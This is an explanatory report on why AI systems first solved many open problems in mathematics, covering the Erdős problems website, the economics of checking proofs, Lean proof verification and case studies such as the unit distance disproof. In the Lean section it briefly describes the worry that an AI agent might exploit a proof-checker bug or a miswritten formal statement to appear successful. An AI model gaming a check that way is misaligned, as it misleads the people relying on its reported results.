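# Why AI advanced first in mathematics: written-down open problems, cheap checking, and whether other fields can work the same way

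## The argument, and what it claims about lists and checking

Since late 2025, AI systems have solved many open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. An open problem is a question that people in a field have stated but, as far as they know, nobody has answered. Most of the systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now work on a single question for hours. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Most other fields have seen nothing comparable, although their researchers can use models from the same companies.

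One explanation for why AI advanced first in mathematics has more to do with how mathematicians organise their work than with the models. Mathematicians keep public lists of open problems, and they can check a proposed answer with little effort. The explanation makes two claims, one about lists and one about checking, and a field can have either without the other. It seems to suggest that other fields wanting the same help from AI should write down their problems, but a list will do little for a field in which nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

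### How fast the problems fell

The best single measure of the change comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and no earlier year had more than four.

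An older estimate suggests how unusual 32 is. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and settled, and found that the unsettled share shrinks roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, about 18 problems in 100 would be settled in 34 years, and about a third of one problem in six months. The comparison is rough because djbinder's 100 problems are a different sample, and Bergal warns that people may remember an old conjecture better if it was solved, and that the hardest ones may be the most notable. Still, 32 is about a hundred times the six-month figure, so even considerable bias would leave a gap.

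Counting mentions favors famous problems, but a ranking made by a different method supports the same conclusion. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems in pairs and judged which mattered more, using criteria such as the significance of a solution and its reach into other fields. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that a single OpenAI release in October contained apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems.

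Later counts do not support the early impression that AI models were good mainly at finding counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general claim. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that counterexamples had settled almost all of the most famous problems solved by AI. He added that models could also prove difficult statements, and that it is surprisingly hard to define what a counterexample is. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

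All of these counts depend on having a list of problems. Without a ranking of the 100 most-discussed open problems in medieval history, nobody could say how many of them had been solved since June. Some of mathematics' lead may therefore reflect only that its progress is easier to count. This probably doesn't explain most of the lead, since an answer to a biological question as famous as the Riemann hypothesis would have been hard to miss.

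### The premises, taken one at a time

Set out in full, the argument rests on four premises about mathematics:

1. Mathematicians have written their open problems down where anyone can find them.
2. The statements are exact, so that two readers would agree on what counts as an answer.
3. The material that a solver needs, such as definitions and earlier theorems, is available in digital form.
4. Anyone with a proposed answer can find out cheaply and reliably whether it is right.

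If all four hold in mathematics and at least one fails in most other fields, people could use models to get results they could trust in mathematics, but could not easily do so elsewhere.

Anyone can write down questions, so the value of a good list lies in how its problems are selected. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out in September that one can generate open problems at will, for example by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that the vast majority are not worth anyone's attention. They connect to nothing else, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. Tao worried that people are now using up good problems faster than new ones appear. A useful problem list is public and maintained, gives an exact statement and a recorded status for each problem, and includes only problems that someone has judged worth listing.

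AI results cluster on such lists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined 50 claims by people who had used AI on open problems, and 14 of them concerned questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands. In August, before the largest releases, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to the same source. The most prestigious list is the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had settled one by the start of 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts two more claimed solutions this year, both made with the help of AI, including one for the Riemann hypothesis. This evidence fits the premise but doesn't establish it, because people notice when a listed problem is solved, and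 a company looking for a target would pick famous problems with or without a list.

Exactness is a matter of degree, even in mathematics. The website Left to Solve gathers 57,410 open problems for AI agents to attack, of which 1,939, about 3%, are in a form that a computer can check. Problem statements in ordinary mathematical English can also mislead a solver. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems in December 2025. Human graders found 63 of its answers technically correct. Fifty of those answered a different question from the one Erdős meant, often a trivial one, because the statement contained an error or the agent took a term in another legitimate sense.

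The premise about digital material is the least controversial. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, stressed that people gave the models both the problems and the history of work on them. Mathematicians work almost entirely with text and symbols, which are easy to give to a model, while a historian's sources may be papers in an archive that nobody has photographed.

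The historian Benjamin Breen put the argument most clearly for people outside mathematics. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, September 2026) offers five questions for deciding whether current models have a fair chance at a problem. Have experts already identified a group of problems that need solving? Is the data fully digital and accessible? Do the problems suit the uneven strengths of current models, which Breen lists as reasoning across languages, advanced mathematics, and independent research through large datasets or across subfields? Would custom-written code help solve them? Can someone clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution? Breen considers this last condition the most important, and thinks it is a big part of why reasoning models have made rapid progress across mathematics but had little effect on the humanities.

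Breen's questions overlap only partly with the four premises. His questions about model strengths and code concern the tool, so their answers will change as the tool does, while the rest concern the field and their answers will change only if people in the field do something. He also has no separate question about exact statements. That may be because in history the lack of exactness shows up later, when two historians disagree about whether a proposed answer answers anything. He concludes that only a fairly narrow range of historical problems, including codebreaking, meets his criteria, and he has tried the models on a few himself.

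### Three uses of a cheap check

Verification is deciding whether a proposed answer is right, a separate job from finding it. Mathematicians have long verified proofs by reading them. They can now also use a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Eureka* (2026) describes how Lean, the proof assistant most common in these cases, uses a small core program to test each step against the stated theorem. Such a check helps at three different moments, not all of which need a list.

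Automatic checking helps first during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question many times, and a program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people to say which outputs they prefer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives mathematics as the standard case where those human preferences aren't needed, because a simple function can often check whether an answer is correct.

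*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that the newer method applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Successes may also be rare. If every attempt at a question scores zero, the model has nothing to imitate. Training therefore needs many questions that the model can sometimes answer. Exercises with known answers will do, but most famous open problems are a poor choice. So a field without a list of open problems could still support this kind of training if it had plenty of settled questions and a program to mark the answers.

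Users can have a model try an open problem again and again, but this only helps if they can recognise a correct attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programming tasks, where the usual check is a set of tests. Some wrong programs passed the tests, and weaker models wrote more of them. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing time was treated as free. They named proof checkers as the exception, because a proof that passes is correct, so a user can keep trying until one does. *Eureka* reports a later experiment that supports this. An elaborate agent resolved nine open Erdős problems, and a basic loop, in which a model proposed proofs and Lean checked them, resolved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest.

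The remaining use of checking comes after the search, when other people have to decide whether to believe the result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day to confirm the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. That works for one result, but OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and few fields could spare enough referees to check that many. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

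### What a check costs, and what a leaky one lets through

An invented example shows how much the price of a check matters. Suppose that one attempt by a model at some kind of problem costs $10 and has a 2% chance of being right, and that the check makes no mistakes. Then

cost per true result = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / chance of success

because at 2% a user needs 50 attempts, on average, for each right answer, and has to check every one.

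| Invented check | Price of one check | Cost per true result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer runs a proof assistant | $0.10 | $505 |
| An expert reads for a day | $800 | $40,500 |
| A laboratory runs an experiment | $50,000 | about $2.5 million |

The model is the same in every row, yet the last result costs about 5,000 times as much as the first. If attempts became free, the user with the ten-cent check would pay $5 for a result instead of $505, while the laboratory would save only $500 out of $2.5 million. Cheaper AI therefore saves almost nothing in a field where checking is the main expense. A model that is right more often would cut the cost of a result by the same proportion in all three cases.

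Actual costs in mathematics are of the same order as those in the top row, or somewhat higher. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions for its ten results of August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 in all, according to an announcement quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. For the October release, Leech and colleagues make a very rough guess of $100 to $1,000 per result. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 before anybody checked it. Easier problems cost much less. *Eureka* reports $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, for a set of competition problems already stated in Lean.

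So far the example has assumed a perfect check. Now let it pass 5% of wrong answers. That percentage is its false-acceptance rate, and 5% sounds respectable. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and 980 wrong. The check passes all 20 right ones and 49 of the wrong ones, so of the 69 answers it accepts, only 20 are true, or 29%. In general, if p is the chance of success, f the false-acceptance rate and t the share of right answers that the check accepts, the true share of accepted answers is

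tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this as a ceiling and shows that more attempts bring a user closer to it but never above it. With the numbers here, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one right answer, but a user who picks at random from the accepted answers gets a right one only about 29% of the time.

The ceiling also drops as problems get harder. If the chance of success falls from 2% to 0.1%, only about 2% of the answers accepted by the same check are true. For 95% of accepted answers to be true at the 2% success rate, the check could pass only about one in a thousand wrong answers. By definition, most attempts at open problems fail, so these problems need far better checks than homework does.

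Repeating a poor check also doesn't always produce a better one, because an answer that looks right to one judge tends to look right to the next. On one set of mathematics questions, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems is a real case with a similar outcome. Its checker, a language model that read ordinary prose, passed 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. Of the 200 that people could grade definitely, Feng and colleagues report that 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Thirteen of the 200 (6.5%) also answered the intended question. Thirteen out of 700 is close to the 2% in the invented example, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating the ratio as a success rate for proofs, because eight of the 13 problems already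 had a solution in the literature.

A check that makes errors can still be useful as a screen before a better one. In the invented example, if a ten-cent check with the 5% error rate comes first and the expert reads only the 69 answers it passes, the cost per true result falls from $40,500 to about $3,300. If the laboratory replaces the expert, the cost falls from $2.5 million to about $173,000. Google's team worked in much the same way. The language model cut 700 answers to 212, mathematicians from other specialities quickly cut those to 27, and a few specialists studied the rest. The saving is large, but the final step still needs somebody whose judgement other people accept, and more screening cannot replace that step in a field that lacks it.

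### Other explanations for the lead

A rival explanation is that AI advanced first in mathematics because models had more reasoning to learn from, rather than because of lists and easy checking. Mathematicians publish their reasoning step by step, and there is a great deal of it in textbooks, papers and online forums. This differs from the premise about digital material, which concerns what a solver can consult on a particular problem. If the amount of text explains the early progress, other fields that write down their reasoning at length should follow soon, whether or not they have lists.

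Another explanation is that mathematics needs no experiments. A model can go from question to answer without waiting for cells to grow or survey responses to arrive. This overlaps with easy checking, but scientists often need experiments to find an answer as well as to confirm it, so a quick way to confirm answers would not remove the wait.

AI companies may also have chosen mathematics as a showcase. Proving a famous theorem makes a good announcement, and The Irish Times' *The end of maths as we know it?* (2026) describes technology firms boasting of a future in which AI solves mathematical problems without human involvement. If so, mathematics leads because the companies have put their effort and computing power into it, and the lead should shrink when they turn to something else.

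## The Erdős problems website

Many of the open problems on which AI got early results came from one website, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started in 2023. It collects questions that Paul Erdős posed or made popular, mostly in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things) and graph theory (the study of networks of points and links). Bloom was recording which problems were open before language models could do much with them. Several teams have since run models on hundreds of his entries and reported the failures along with the successes, so the site is a good place to see how a list of open problems helps.

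### From scattered questions to a list

Erdős, who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and left questions in many of them, as well as in letters to other mathematicians. He offered his own money for solutions to some, $10 or $25 for a small problem and thousands of dollars for one he thought hard or important. The prizes give a rough idea of how he ranked his questions. Nobody had gathered all the questions in one place. The closest to a full collection was a page that students of the mathematician Fan Chung began in 2010. According to UCSD's *About this Website*, it has 170 problems, all in graph theory.

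Bloom wanted a list for himself because he struggled to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He told Quanta Magazine that he put a couple of hundred online, half expecting nobody else to use them. He hoped that techniques unknown to Erdős would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

Besides copying out the questions, Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős had written ambiguously, as he sometimes did. Bloom gave each problem its own page, with references and a status. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, lists several labels besides "open" and "solved", including "falsifiable" for open problems that a single finite counterexample would disprove, and "verifiable" for open problems that a single finite example would prove. These labels would be useful to anyone planning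 a computer search. Bloom adds a disclaimer that a problem's open status reflects his current belief.

In August 2025 the site added a comment section, which gave users an informal way to check answers. That October Wouter van Doorn, who worked for a customer service company and had once nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, began commenting on Problem 1102. When he posted some progress in November, Terence Tao replied within a day that the argument had a flaw. They went back and forth until Tao agreed that it worked.

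### What "open" meant

*You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024) lists 589 problems on the site in April 2024, of which 159 had solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives a count for October 2025, and the tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era* has followed the site's data since September 2025.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Open | Share solved | Source |
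|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | 27% | escabeche |
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | 35% | *Erdős problems in the AI era* |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | 38% | *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | 41% | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | 46% | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47% | *Erdős problems in the AI era* |

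Small differences between rows mean little, because the sources may group the in-between labels differently. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 224, but the number of open ones barely changed because Bloom and his contributors kept adding problems. The tracking page shows 177 changes from open to solved in that time. Another 54 problems were already solved when added, and six went back from solved to open.

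The last row is probably out of date. The data include no status changes from the first 17 days of October, so they don't reflect OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, which included solutions to many of the hardest problems on the site.

Some problems on the site change from open to solved because someone finds an already published proof. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI went on to find old solutions to ten problems in all. By February 2026 AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems from open to solved, mostly by searching the literature.

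In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. Some solutions were very hard to find this way. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. Feng and colleagues note that in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the conjecture in Problem 707, Marshall Hall published an example that disproves it.

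These mistakes led mathematicians to spend time on problems that others had already solved. But people found the mistakes only because the problems had been listed. Once Problem 339 was listed as open, someone could point out that it had already been solved.

### From Problem 333 to Problem 1196

In December 2025 two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers, and announced it as perhaps the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself. Barreto admitted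 the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Ten days later he posted an answer to Problem 728. The problem uses factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The question is how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! exactly. Without some limit on a and b the question has easy answers, and the site's version left the intended limit unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes what followed. The first proof solved one reading of the problem, and people on the forum agreed to count it as a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the reading they had agreed on. The reply was yes, and by 6 January Aristotle, a program from the startup Harmonic, had turned the new argument into a proof in Lean. A user who had often found old solutions in such cases looked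 for one and found none.

The proof uses an old theorem about carrying digits. When a number m is added to itself in base p, where p is a prime, the number of carries equals the number of times p divides (2m)!/(m!m!). The problem reduces to finding an m that produces enough carries for every small prime at once, and a counting argument shows that such an m exists. Sothanaphan calls problem 728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own, but the idea was close to existing work. Carl Pomerance, who had published on related questions in 2015, said when asked that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor.

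Problem 1196 mattered more. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. In 1935 Erdős showed that the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members of any such set stays below a fixed bound. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the most this sum can exceed 1 by shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. Output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested proving this with a kind of random walk whose steps are weighted according to prime powers. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's 1935 paper. It also uses the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a short proof of a third result.

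Price is one of the authors, along with Tao, though by his own account he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs. He used to give each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot and ask it to look for errors. He still needed experts to confirm the result, and Barreto helped him find them.

### Google DeepMind's two runs

We don't know how many problems hobbyists tried without success, but Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700. Feng and colleagues sort Aletheia's 13 correct answers to the intended questions as follows.

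| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Correct argument, but people later found an older solution | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| The agent pointed to an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

So four answers were new, and nine were old in some way. An earlier tally, which *From Solvers to Research* repeats, had five new and eight old. At one stage the team thought it had nine new solutions. Every reduction came from finding older work, none from a mathematical error. The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant than checking the proofs. A proof assistant would not have helped with the searching or the interpretation.

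Four new answers out of 700 is about 0.6%, and the team thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Some were at the level of student exercises, and the team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

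Google's team could have prevented some of the agent's misreadings by giving it the conventions for technical terms that Bloom's site sets out. Others were harder to prevent, such as the misreading of Problem 75, which Bloom had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers but which Erdős had worded incorrectly.

Google DeepMind's later run avoided many of these difficulties by starting from statements in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of such statements, with Bloom's site as one of its main sources. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 statements from Erdős problems then in the collection. The agent resolved nine (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each success would have cost nearly $12,000, including the money spent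 on the 344 failures.

In a sample of the failures, the agent had often left unproved a smaller claim that contained the whole difficulty, or relied on a nonexistent theorem that it attributed to the literature. Lean rejects proofs with gaps, so neither error could produce a false success.

A Lean proof does not establish what the original question meant, though. For Problem 125 and part of Problem 741, Erdős had written "density" without specifying which of several definitions he meant. The agent solved one version, people amended the statements, and it then solved the amended versions too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed the nine results and found that they covered seven numbered problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. The others were parts or variants, or depended on how one read the question. The success rate of nine in 353 is therefore a fair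 measure of how often the agent proved formal statements, but it overstates how often the agent solved Erdős problems.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points are placed on a flat sheet. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has a neighbour to its right and another above it.

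A grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart if a longer distance serves as the unit. Suppose the grid has n points at whole-number positions. A point is 5 away from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from the points three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 partners for each point that isn't near the edge. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those partners one unit away, giving about 6n pairs. A distance of √325 gives 24 partners, and so about 12n pairs, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15².

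In bigger grids, points can have even more partners at a single distance. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can reach about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the count grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more pairs. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the count can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody had narrowed the gap much since. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

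Most experts believed the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved it, with a family of arrangements that have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not aimed it at this one. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that 0.014 works. The gain at that exponent is slow, since n must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ before the average point has twice as many partners. But the conjecture was about long-run growth, and n^(1 + δ) eventually overtakes Erdős's grid for any fixed δ above zero. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a gap remains between the new exponent and the upper bound of 4/3.

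The counterexample builds on the grid, whose points can be treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, which correspond to grids in spaces of many dimensions. It then took the points inside a bounded region and projected them onto the plane so that a great many pairs were one unit apart.

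In the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explained why people had probably missed this approach. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one new number system and let the region grow. This gives the same bound whichever system one chooses, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and increased the number of dimensions. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences of number systems exist.

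Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the result to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation. He had also been relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things than having the major new idea that a proof seemed to need. Bloom thought the result taught mathematicians something about geometry, but probably less than a proof would have. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample and failed, warned against calling the construction obvious in hindsight.

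Melanie Matchett Wood's comment is the most relevant to the value of a list of open problems. She believed the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. She added that one success doesn't show how often AI models have claimed proofs and been wrong.

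### What the list contributed

The list may have mattered very little for the unit distance problem, which had been well known for decades and which OpenAI could have found without Bloom. But few people would have known about Problem 728, let alone tried it. Daniel Litt, who also co-wrote the companion paper, pointed out that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through entire lists and solving some of the entries, whereas a human mathematician chooses a few questions and stays with them. Models can't be used this way until someone writes the list, and the list matters most for the problems that nobody would have chosen.

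The site also helped people catch errors. It took hours to discover that Problem 333 had already been solved, and two days to get from a partial answer to a full one on Problem 728. This worked because people who knew the literature were already reading the page where the claim appeared. Without those readers, Barreto's first announcement would have stood longer. Google's agent had found the 1977 solution to Problem 333 in early December, but its results weren't public yet.

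The problems varied widely in difficulty, so weak models could solve some of them and people could see progress early. But the variation also made the number of solved problems a poor measure of ability, and Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark for this reason. He said many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that people had forgotten until his site made them popular. In August 2026 he picked 65 problems that he considered among the hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures to prove or disprove. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

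Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300, and required a proof in Lean. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 in all, Astra resolved five. One of these was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the usual announcements of success as "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed list supplies the denominator, which is the number of problems attempted, but the success rate still depends on the quality of the list. Aletheia's 700 problems included some that had already been solved and others that were worded incorrectly, whereas an expert had reviewed the 68 conjectures.

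Others think the subject matters more than the list. According to Quanta Magazine, AI has done well on Erdős problems mainly because they belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. On this view, AI would have made much less progress on equally well-stated problems from another part of mathematics.

A list of open problems and a suitable subject can help explain where AI succeeded first, but the results on the 68 conjectures show that they can't explain when. These conjectures come from the same fields as the rest of the site, and most were not solved by any model tested that summer. In October, OpenAI's release solved many of them at once, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. Neither the list nor the subject had changed, so the difference must have come from stronger models or more computing.

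The site's history doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the models either. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. From September 2025 to October 2026, the rate was about 13 a month. Better models could explain the increase, but so could the comment section, which opened just before the increase began. In both periods, many of the changes came from finding old solutions.

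Tsoukalas and colleagues also gave their agent four open questions in algebraic geometry, and it solved two, one of which had been open for about 15 years. Four questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that exactly stated problems outside Erdős's favourite subjects may be within reach. In May, Litt, who works in algebraic geometry, said that AI had so far had minimal impact there, though he didn't expect that to last. He also said that many mathematicians in his area work on programs, meaning long efforts to build up a theory, rather than on separate problems. If so, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because Erdős's questions are short and mostly independent, which made them easy for Bloom to list and easy to give to a model one at a time.

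## How mathematical results are checked: the proofs of late 2026

The invented example of a ten-cent check assumed that someone had already written the proof in Lean. Until recently, writing it was the expensive part, and mathematicians relied mostly on referees, the experts who read a paper before a journal accepts it. In 2026 AI models began to write the Lean proofs as well. OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November were two large tests of how cheap checking had become.

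### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This one has one of each:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem six_is_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The line that starts with `def` defines a term. `n : Nat` means that n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Prop` means that `IsEven n` is a statement, which may be true or false. The part after `:=` defines `IsEven n` to mean that n equals 2 times k for some k. The line that starts with `theorem` names the theorem and, after the colon, states that 6 is even. The part after `:=` is the proof, which consists of the number 3 and `rfl`, short for reflexivity. `rfl` proves an equation if the two sides are equal once Lean has worked them out.

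Lean checks this proof much as other programming languages check types. A type is a category of data, such as whole numbers or text, and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is a value of that type, called a proof term. *The Math Is Haunted*, from overreacted, compares a theorem to a function whose return type is the statement.

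The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks proofs. In this example it looks up `IsEven`, which requires a proof to supply a number k and show that 6 = 2 × k. It multiplies 2 by the 3 given in the proof, gets 6 on both sides and accepts the proof. If the author had written 4, the kernel would have rejected it. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, so anyone checking a file must make sure no `sorry` remains.

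Few people write long proof terms by hand. Most use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give the example `theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide`. The tactic `decide` produces a very short term, and the kernel establishes that the equation is true mostly by computation. The kernel checks every term in the same way, so nobody has to trust the tactic or AI model that produced it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

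People do have to trust the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and people reported a short burst of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what its users had asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent try this unless told to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

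### What a passing check leaves open

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Statement fidelity, the match between the two, can fail because of a single symbol. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here it is in Lean, followed by a version with a mistake:

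```
def TwinPrimes : Prop := ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)

def Miswritten : Prop := ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

`TwinPrimes` means that for every N there is a p such that p is larger than N and both p and p + 2 are prime. `Miswritten` has an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of the first "and". It requires only a p such that, if p is larger than N, then both p and p + 2 are prime. Zero satisfies this for every N, because zero is never larger than N and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a one-line proof of `Miswritten` that has nothing to do with primes.

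A mistake can also make a formal statement trivially false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His example states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI agent told to prove or disprove the statement could easily disprove it and appear to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

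Anyone who knows Lean would notice that error, since the statement is two lines long, but other statements are much longer. Mathlib, Lean's volunteer-built library of formal mathematics, doesn't yet have all the terms needed to state the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Buzzard reports that a recent attempt to state it needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against an error that makes the statement false, but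 not against one that makes it too easy to prove.

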